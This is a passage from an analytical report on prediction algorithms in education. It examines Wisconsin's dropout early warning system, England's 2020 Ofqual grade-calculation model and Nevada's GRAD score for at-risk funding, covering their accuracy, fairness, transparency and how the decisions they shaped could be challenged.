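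*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, compared these labels with the later results of about 215,000 eighth-graders. The approximate figures below are per 1,000 students and are based on the study's rounded percentages.

| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
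|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |

The red label caught about half of the students who did not graduate on time, and about 70% of the students who received it graduated anyway. Similarly, The Markup reports that in a test of the system, 74% of the students whom DEWS predicted would not graduate on time graduated on time. In PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023), the reporter who led the investigation explains that the department accepted more false alarms to miss fewer future dropouts. DEWS was right about 97% of the time when it predicted that a student would graduate, which is less impressive than it sounds because around 90% of all Wisconsin students graduate on time.

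### What the state told schools

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction explained the score in a guide for school staff, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, which states that a student with a score of 60 resembles earlier students who graduated on time 60% of the time. But Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating on time. About 80% of White students with scores of about 35 graduated on time, while non-White students reached the same graduation rate at a score of about 60. The scores ranked students in roughly the right order, but a counsellor who relied on the guide's explanation would have thought many students were far more likely to drop out than they were.

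The guide lists attendance, suspensions, moves and test results as inputs, along with "a combination of student demographic attributes" used to compare each student with similar ones, but it does not name those attributes. The DEWS Action Guide, which advised schools on using the predictions, does not mention race, gender or lunch status, according to The Markup. A superintendent could have read both documents without learning that race affected students' scores.

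The dashboard also rated each student on four things a school might change: attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results. These ratings looked like reasons for the overall label, and the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Early Warning Systems* encourages schools to use them that way, for example by working on attendance with a high-risk student whose attendance is low. But three of the four ratings came from fixed rules, not from the model. A student who missed more than 20 days of school was rated high risk for attendance, for instance, and one who changed schools more than once in a year was rated high risk for mobility. These ratings didn't show how much absences or moves had contributed to a student's score. A student could be low risk on all four and still be high risk overall because of her family's income, her race and her school, and the dashboard would not have shown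 her counsellor why.

Staff also got little help in deciding what to do. A fact sheet from the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction compares the label to a car's "check engine" light and warns that not every flagged student will drop out. The Action Guide told schools to act on high-risk students first, but Perdomo and colleagues note that the help those students got, such as tutoring or counselling, could differ from school to school. Sara Croney, superintendent of the Maple district, told The Markup that the state "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" DEWS predicts graduation, which is a poor basis for deciding who is disruptive, but middle schools in Racine once used it to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom.

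The department had known about the problem for years. *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) discusses how the state might get its predictions into wider use. In a public records request, *WI DPI and Midwest REL DEWS study*, Feathers (2023) quotes a July 2016 working paper that describes an unpublished study of middle school principals. One of the study's main themes was that the link between DEWS and interventions was "not as strong as it could be".

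### How many districts used it

Perdomo and colleagues obtained login records for 2018 to 2021 and found that about two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year. When The Markup surveyed districts in 2023, about 30 of the 80 that replied (38%) said they used the predictions.

The two figures measure different things. Staff could download every score in a single visit, so the researchers counted a district as a user if anyone logged in once during the year. That person might have been an administrator who never shared the list. Survey respondents said whether they used the predictions, but they might not have known what their colleagues did. Staff in the Cudahy district first told The Markup that they had not known about DEWS. The survey was also informal and reached fewer than a fifth of the state's 400-odd districts, so it cannot give a reliable statewide percentage.

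Both could be roughly right if many districts opened the list and did little with it. Small districts, where teachers tend to know their students, logged in somewhat less often than larger ones, so the share of students whose scores somebody looked at was higher than the share of districts that logged in. Neither source shows how many students got help because of a label.

### The 42-point gap

In 2021 the department analysed whether DEWS treated racial groups fairly but did not publish the result. The Markup obtained the analysis and reported that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students. It described this rate as how often the system was wrong when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. Taken literally, that is the share of flagged students who graduated on time, or 100% minus the system's precision.

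That reading of the figure is unlikely to be right. In the test, 74% of all flagged students graduated. If flagged Black students had graduated at the highest rate of any group, at least 74% of them would have graduated, but only 71% of all Black students in Wisconsin did. DEWS would have been flagging Black students who were more likely to graduate than Black students in general, which makes no sense for a system that sorted students fairly well. The Berkeley results also count against this reading, because White students graduated more often than non-White students at any given score, so a red label should have been wrong more often for White students.

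The number makes sense as the false-alarm rate in the usual statistical meaning, the share flagged among students who did graduate, which depends heavily on how often each group graduates. Suppose that the red label caught half of the non-graduates in each group and that 30% of red labels were correct in each, about what the Berkeley figures imply for all students together. With the 2022 graduation rates, the formula relating these measures gives

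Black students: 0.5 × (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.29 / 0.71) ≈ 48%

White students: 0.5 × (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.06 / 0.94) ≈ 7%

The gap is about 40 points, close to the department's 42. This reading is an inference, because the department's definition is not public, but the other reading conflicts with everything else known about the system.

If it is right, a Black student who was on course to graduate had perhaps a 50% chance of a red label, compared with less than 10% for a similar White student. A wrong label does serious harm if it makes teachers expect less of the student. Perdomo and colleagues found a different problem for schools that handed out help by score. White students got lower scores than non-White students who were equally likely to graduate, so White students would have been ahead in the queue for help. Black students could therefore be labelled too often and still be helped too late.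 Which problem mattered more depends on how schools used the list, which the state did not track.

### Whether the label helped students

A red label was supposed to bring a student help and so make the prediction wrong. To test this, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the line between yellow and red. A student whose score fell slightly below the line was hardly different from one slightly above it, but only the first got the red label, so a jump in graduation rates at the line would be the label's effect. They fitted

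graduated = α + τH + γd + βdH

Here d is the distance of a student's adjusted score (the score plus its margin of error) from the threshold of 78.5, and H is 1 for a student with a red label and 0 otherwise. The equation has a separate straight line on each side of the threshold, and τ is the gap between the lines at that point.

Among 1,888 students within one point of the cutoff for a red label, the label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 12). A yellow label instead of a green one added about 2 points (−3 to 7). The researchers found that students on both sides of the cutoff had similar attendance and backgrounds, with no sign that anyone had manipulated scores to move students across it. The estimate for the red label was 5.7 points when they halved the range of scores around the cutoff and 2.4 when they doubled it, and every confidence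 interval included zero.

An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The study is too imprecise to show whether there was an effect of that size. It also covers only students near the line, in districts that logged in at least once a year, including districts that then ignored the list. And because it compares students labeled red with students labeled yellow, it would miss any benefit that both groups received from their school's help.

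The paper's wording changed between drafts. The abstract of April 2023 reported "no evidence that it has led to improved graduation rates". By September the researchers wrote that the label plausibly helped by a few points. In the abstract of the conference version, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) write that DEWS "may have caused a single-digit percentage increase" but that they cannot rule out no effect. The Markup, working from the prepublication findings, reported that DEWS had no effect on the graduation of students it labelled high risk. That is a stronger claim than even the first draft made, because a lack of evidence for an effect doesn't show that there was none.

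If DEWS worked, some of its false alarms would be students who graduated because the label got them help. But even if the label raised the graduation rate by 12 points, the top of the estimate's interval, about 62% of flagged students would have graduated without it, compared with the 74% who did. This assumes that the effect near the cutoff also holds for students with lower scores.

### Targeting schools instead of students

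Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed a score for each student. They trained two models on the same records, adding public data on districts' incomes and spending. One model used all the data. The other used only facts about a student's school and district, so it gave nearly the same score to everyone at the same school. They compared the 11% of students each model ranked as most at risk, the same share that DEWS labeled red. Of the students chosen by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen by the school and district model.

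If help adds 5 points to a student's chance of graduating, it adds the same number of graduates in either group, because neither group is close to 100%. The researchers conclude that the school-based list would serve just as well. It would also need less personal data and be easier to understand, and a state could use it to direct school-wide improvements, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools, with graduation rates near 70%, accounted for a tenth of the students who left without a diploma. More than 90% of the students in those five schools qualified for free or reduced-price lunch.

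The argument assumes that help benefits every student equally. Of every 100 students on the individual list, 39 would not graduate, compared with 32 on the school list. If a programme helped one in ten of these students graduate and did nothing for the rest, it would add about a fifth more graduates by using the individual list. But the students on the school list had better attendance and test scores, and the researchers think they might respond better to help because they are closer to graduating. Nobody has tested in Wisconsin which group benefits more.

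Targeting schools also misses struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of students in the test data had less than a 90% predicted chance of graduating under the full model but were not on the school-based list. Their schools tend to have more money and fewer students in difficulty, so a counsellor is more likely to notice them without software. A state could allocate money by school and rely on staff to find these students, roughly as small districts already seemed to do.

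There is a legal argument for the same change. García Mathewson's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* quotes Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, on the rule that a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropouts is such an interest, but the state would struggle to defend using race in a system it could not show to work. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, suggested using aggregate data where that is enough. One of the Berkeley model's inputs is the share of non-White students in a year group, but the model does not mark down an individual child for being Black.

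### The state's defence and the students' views

The department's spokeswoman, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup that DEWS was not racist. "It's math that reflects our systems," she wrote, adding that the education system is systemically racist and that this is why the department needs such tools. When The Markup sent her its findings, she replied that it had "a fundamental misunderstanding of how this system works" but did not say what the misunderstanding was. Speaking to PBS Wisconsin, she agreed that the words on a label can affect students and said she wished schools did not need one, but that they have to identify students before they can offer them support.

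This is a reasonable defence of prediction in general, but it applies to DEWS only if the labels led to support, and the department offered no evidence that they did.

None of the students Feathers interviewed had known DEWS existed. Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a high school in Kenosha, said it makes students of colour feel "like they automatically have less". Kennise Perry, who thinks her schools probably considered her high risk, said people who cared about her and gave her a second chance had made the difference for her. In a joint article for The Markup, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, who ran the Black Student Union at Cudahy High School, objected to the state's use of race and to the label itself. Newton called the label unmotivating for students who are already struggling. Townsend wanted the state to use its data to improve conditions in schools like those she had attended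 on the north side of Milwaukee. The Berkeley researchers recommend something similar.

These are the views of a few students who had heard about DEWS from a reporter investigating it. They show how students react to the label, but not how it affected those who never learned of it. For those students, the risk was that the label would influence what teachers thought of them. Feathers pointed out that high school staff might see a new ninth-grader's label before they knew anything else about her.

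### The end of DEWS

In September 2023 a department spokesman told García Mathewson that the department was studying its early warning systems and considering changes. The following month the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) wrote to district administrators that it had decided to "pause" DEWS and a sister system that predicted college readiness, and that schools would lose access to the data on 12 October. It said it was doing so to explore tools that meet the current needs of staff and students. The department did not mention race or accuracy in the letter, and it told districts to rely on their own data in the meantime.

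The pause seems to have become permanent. In August 2026 the department's web page still carried the 2023 notice that the department was evaluating the future of the systems, and mentioned no replacement for them.

Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate has risen since, from 90.1% in 2022–23 to 91.1% the year after, according to WPR, the state's public radio network. Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal* gives 92% for 2024–25, the highest since the current measure began. The increase is weak evidence for or against DEWS. Students who graduated on time in 2025 were in ninth grade in 2021–22, so they had been through the years in which DEWS scored them. The gap in graduation rates between White and Black students was 23 percentage points in 2023–24, the same as in 2022.

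### What a better explanation would have changed

Schools would probably have used DEWS differently if they had known certain facts about it. When The Markup first asked Cudahy about the system, staff said that counsellors were "excited about this resource". After reading the findings, the superintendent, Tina Owen-Moore, replied, "That certainly changes my perspective!!" She had learned how the system worked and how often it was wrong. This is transparency rather than an explanation of any one student's score, and it rightly made her trust DEWS less. The state could have given every district the same information in a paragraph: most students with a red label graduate, the scores understate students' chances, and race and income are among the inputs.

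Explanations of individual scores would have been less useful. A faithful explanation would have told some counsellors that a student was labelled red largely because of her school and her family's income. The counsellors could not have changed either, but the explanation would have stopped them from blaming her attendance. Combining the explanations for a whole school might have persuaded officials that the school needed help more than it needed a list of names, but they could already see that from a table of graduation rates by school.

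The department found the 42-point gap by counting errors in each group, and an explanation of a single score would not have revealed it. The department had that result in 2021 and left the labels on the dashboards for two more years. Explanations also could not have supplied the tutors and counsellors that the $20 million might have paid for.

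## Disputed calculations in England and Nevada

Wisconsin's schools knew little about how DEWS scored their students, and the state did not share its own fairness analysis. By contrast, when England's exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades in 2020 for students who could not sit their exams, it published more than 300 pages on the method and the results. The government abandoned the calculated grades four days later.

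### How Ofqual calculated a grade

In March 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of Covid-19. They included A-levels, which students take at 18 and universities use to choose applicants. Schools instead sent exam boards the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and a ranking of all their students in each subject.

According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers' grades would have raised the share of A and A* grades from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Ministers had told Ofqual to keep results close to those of earlier years, so the exam boards adjusted the grades with a statistical model. Ofqual tested several models on past results, and one factor in its choice was how easily the model could be explained to schools.

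For a class of ordinary size, the chosen model used the teachers' ranking and ignored their grades. The exam board worked through each subject in each school as follows:

1. It calculated the share of the school's recent students who had achieved each grade or better in the subject.
2. It used national records to predict how those past students should have done, given their average results at GCSE, the exams that students take at 16. It made the same prediction for the current class.
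3. It raised or lowered the school's past results by the difference between the two predictions. If some students had no GCSE records, it made a smaller adjustment.
4. It handed out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
5. It moved the grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's results into line with a national prediction.

Steps 1 to 3 amount to the formula

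P = c + r(q − p)

For a given grade, c is the share of past students who achieved that grade or better, p is the share of those students predicted to do so, and q is the share of the current class predicted to do so. The factor r is the proportion of students with GCSE records among past students or current ones, whichever is lower.

### One class

Suppose a college has 20 physics students and had 60 over the previous three years. GCSE records exist for 90% of the past students and 80% of the current ones, so r is 0.8. The current class did slightly better at GCSE.

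| Grade or better | Past students (c) | Change in prediction (q − p) | Result (P) | Students, by the model | Students, by their teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 0 | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| A | 20% | +5 | 24% | 5 | 7 |
| B | 50% | +5 | 54% | 11 | 14 |
| C | 80% | +5 | 84% | 17 | 19 |
| D | 95% | +2.5 | 97% | 19 | 20 |
| E | 100% | 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 |

Under the model, 11 students can get a B or better, because 54% of 20 is 10.8. Priya, whose teachers ranked her 12th and gave her a B, gets a C. Eight of the 20 students get one grade lower than their teachers gave them. One of them is the lowest-ranked student, who gets an E instead of a D because the formula predicts 0.6 Es for the class, which rounds up to one.

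Step 5 could still change some grades. The model gave every student an artificial mark, with 100 marks to a grade and a provisional boundary of 400 for a B. The student ranked 11th is 52.5% of the way down the class, so her mark is

100 × [4 + (54 − 52.5) / (54 − 24)] = 405

If too many students nationally had Bs, the boards would raise the boundary, and at 406 she would drop to a C as well.

Priya's place in the ranking is the only part of this calculation that reflects her own work. Her GCSE results count only towards the average strength of her class.

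### Why small classes were different

Past results say little about a class of four, and Ofqual wanted to avoid adjustments it could not defend. It therefore measured a class's size by combining this year's students with past ones:

H = 1 / (0.5/n + 0.5/m)

Here n is the number of current students and m the number of past ones. If H was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If H was above 15, as in Priya's class, where it is 30, the grades were based only on the statistics. For values in between, the board combined the two. A Latin class of 6 with 12 past students has an H of 8, so the teachers' grades would count for 70% and the statistics for 30%.

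Teachers were generous, so this helped students in subjects with small classes. Among students with GCSE records, the share of A and A* grades exceeded the national prediction by 19.7 percentage points in Latin and 0.4 in mathematics. Ofqual could have cancelled out the overall increase by grading larger classes more severely. It decided against this because students in those classes would have been worse off than in a normal year.

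### Who gained and who lost

The model lowered about 281,000 A-level grades (39.1%), mostly by one grade. It left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Results were still better than the year before, with 27.6% of grades at A or A*. The improvement was much larger in some kinds of school than in others.

| Type of school or college | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
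| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Small classes are more common in independent schools, which probably explains much of their gain. Ofqual compared the differences with those of a typical year. But the largest and smallest changes in this table differ by 4.4 points, compared with less than one point for the same schools a year earlier.

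Ofqual also reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any group of students. It aimed to avoid widening existing gaps, so a method that preserved a school's disadvantage could meet that aim.

In a trial on 2019 data, the model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. A one-grade error can mean that a student loses a university place. Teachers had also never ranked the 2019 students, so the trial could not include teachers' ranking mistakes.

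### From results day to withdrawal

Scotland published adjusted results on 4 August 2020 and withdrew the adjustments a week later. The English government then promised that students could appeal using their mock exam marks. A-level results came out on 13 August. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for the mock-exam appeals and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August Ofqual and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, gave up the calculated grades. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. At least 37.7% of A-level grades were therefore A or A*.

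The Department for Education knew by July 2020 that the grades would be unfair to pupils whose teaching the pandemic had disrupted, according to evidence to the Covid Inquiry summarised by EdCentral. The education magazine Tes reports that Jon Coles, a former senior official at the department, told the inquiry he had warned Williamson of "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of young people. Coles said Williamson replied that Coles might be right but that it was too late. Williamson said he did not recall this, but he told the inquiry that the algorithm was "quite clearly wrong", according to Education Business' *Williamson says many mistakes made over school closures*. Both witnesses were speaking five years later about decisions that had gone badly for them. The inquiry does not appear to have published its own findings on schools by December 2026.

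### Why publishing the method did not save it

Disappointment with grades must have contributed to the 2020 dispute, just as disappointed learners in the peer-grading experiment trusted the grading less. But something made the disappointment harder to accept that year. Teachers' predictions are too high every year, and each summer many students do worse than their teachers expected without the exam system collapsing. The 2020 results were better than usual overall.

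The rule itself is a better candidate. In a normal year, a student who misses a B has written answers that an examiner marked. Priya missed hers because of where her teachers ranked her and how other people did in earlier years. People objected to this before anyone had a grade. In Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of released emails, one writer complains that students would be judged on their schools' past results "and not on individual merit", and that the model would disadvantage improving schools. A clearer explanation would not have answered this complaint, because the writer already understood the method.

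Students also had little chance to contest a grade. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) set out the rules on appeals before results day. Priya could not appeal against her teachers' judgement or her rank. Her college could appeal if someone had used the wrong data, and Ofqual later let schools argue that their past students were a poor guide to the current ones. Ministers also promised appeals based on mock exams, which suggests that they recognised the problem. Fair hearings would have been hard to provide, since appeals against even a tenth of the lowered grades would have meant some 28,000 cases in the weeks before university terms began.

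The timing of Ofqual's disclosure probably mattered less than the rule. Ofqual published a film and a factsheet in advance but told schools in a letter to heads of centre (2020) that it was holding back the precise details until results day. A school with the full method and its own ranking could otherwise have worked out most of its grades early. Earlier publication might have exposed odd cases, such as the E produced by rounding, in time to correct them, but it would not have changed the principle that the critics had already understood and rejected.

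The available evidence is not enough to separate these causes. The government replaced the outcome and the rule on the same day, which also removed most of the need for appeals, so the end of the protests does not show which change people wanted most.

### Nevada's graduation score

Nevada gives school districts extra money for each student it considers "at risk". It used to define these as students eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches. More than half of the state's public school students qualified, according to *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students* by the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now. Educate Nevada Now accepts that covering so many students would have spread the money thinly.

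For 2023–24 Nevada switched to a score made by Infinite Campus, a Minnesota company whose software holds students' records. The company's machine-learning model uses 75 factors to estimate how likely a student is to graduate. Its "GRAD score" runs from 50 to 150, and a low score means a high risk of not graduating. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (2025), an evaluation by the research organisation WestEd, calls Nevada the first state to allocate school funding by a machine-learning measure of this kind. Districts elsewhere use the scores as an early warning system.

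Nevada Department of Education figures show the effect. They exclude students already funded at a higher rate as English learners or through special education.

| | Lunch eligibility | GRAD score, 2023–24 | GRAD score, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students funded as at risk | 271,618 | 63,049 | 60,727 |
| Total at-risk funding | $66.9 million | $197.8 million | $200.1 million |
| Funding per student | about $250 | about $3,140 | about $3,290 |

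The number of Nevada students funded as at-risk fell by 77% while the funding roughly tripled. Most of the fall came from state law, which defines at-risk students as the fifth most in need of help to graduate. The company's algorithm only determines which students are in that fifth, so publishing its code would have barely changed the number funded.

### What the company disclosed

The company described the score without giving its formula. A representative compared it to a credit score and said it could change daily, according to Education Week (2024). *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*, from Great Basin Sun, reports that the known inputs include grades, absences, changes of address and immigrant status. Schools could check the records used in a score but could not recalculate it.

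In testimony to Nevada's school funding commission, Educate Nevada Now (2024) cited a promotional video it had obtained through public records requests. In the video, the company said that customers could have the score "adjusted to meet the bandwidth", meaning the number of students they wanted to serve. The group took this as proof that the state had designed the formula to reduce eligibility. The adjustment may only move the cut-off, but without the formula, outsiders could not tell whether the company would also change how it ranked students.

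School officials sharply criticised the new method and the lower count, according to The Nevada Independent. One practical problem for them was that the list of students kept changing. WestEd compared two successive years and found that 47% of the students on the first list were missing from the second, while nearly as many new students had been added. Some of the missing students had moved away or into another funding category, but more than half dropped off because of their scores. A student can lose the funding by improving, or because others have fallen further behind.

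In Washoe County, which includes Reno, the number of students funded as at-risk fell from 4,912 to 3,147 in a year, and at-risk funding fell by a third, from $15.4 million to $10.4 million. Under a measure based on families' enrolment in welfare programmes, the number of funded students would have fallen by 7% instead of 36%, according to WestEd's presentation in the Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025).

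The same presentation offers some support for the score. About 74% of the funded students also came from families on welfare programmes, and 70% scored at the lowest level in state maths tests. The score was therefore identifying students who needed help, although these figures do not show how many would have failed to graduate. It identified 46% of Black students as at risk, compared with 20% of all students. It also selected boys more often than girls, and commissioners raised legal and ethical concerns about whether a secret formula should use gender. Disclosing the formula would have shown them how much gender counted.

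### Slow changes in Nevada

The commission voted in March 2024 to remove the one-fifth limit from the law and let the State Board of Education set the number of students. In 2025 legislators ordered a full review of the at-risk measure. A board subcommittee began modelling replacements based on family poverty and test results, and its advisers warned against relying too heavily on opaque algorithms (Nevada State Board of Education, *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting*, 2025). In November 2025 commissioners asked about a simpler index that would match the score's accuracy with fewer inputs.

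None of this had changed the law by May 2026, when the Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed the one-fifth limit among possible subjects for a bill. In November 2026 officials were still proposing changes to the wider funding formula to make districts' budgets more stable, according to Hernandez (2026), in *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?*

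A simpler index would let districts check the arithmetic, but it might not make their budgets more stable. WestEd attributes much of the instability to funding a small, precisely chosen group. Any measure whose cutoff falls where many struggling students are clustered will move some of them across it each year.

### Disclosure and the right to challenge

To challenge a decision, a person needs information, grounds that could change the result, and somewhere to take the complaint. England supplied the information. Priya could have read the whole method, reproduced her C and found no mistake, but she would still have had no grounds for appeal, because the calculation did not use her own work. The kind of explanation that European data protection law can require would not have changed that. A useful right to challenge would have had to let her submit other evidence, such as coursework or a mock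 exam, and have her grade based on that evidence instead of the rule.

Nevada's districts could complain to bodies including the commission, the State Board and the legislature, but they could not test the score. They argued from its results instead, which was enough to start a review but not to get a quick decision. Disclosure also mattered for groups in England, where Ofqual's own table of results by type of school gave critics official figures for the unequal effect.

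The two cases cannot show whether a published method earns more trust than a secret one. England's method set a one-time grade during a pandemic, and named students lost university places. Nevada's affected yearly payments to districts, and a family might never learn that its child had a score. Neither government measured trust before and after. Both cases are also well documented because people fought over them, while a published method that everyone accepts attracts little documentation. They also provide little evidence about explanations of single predictions, such as a list of reasons beside a student's name, because neither dispute was about such an explanation.
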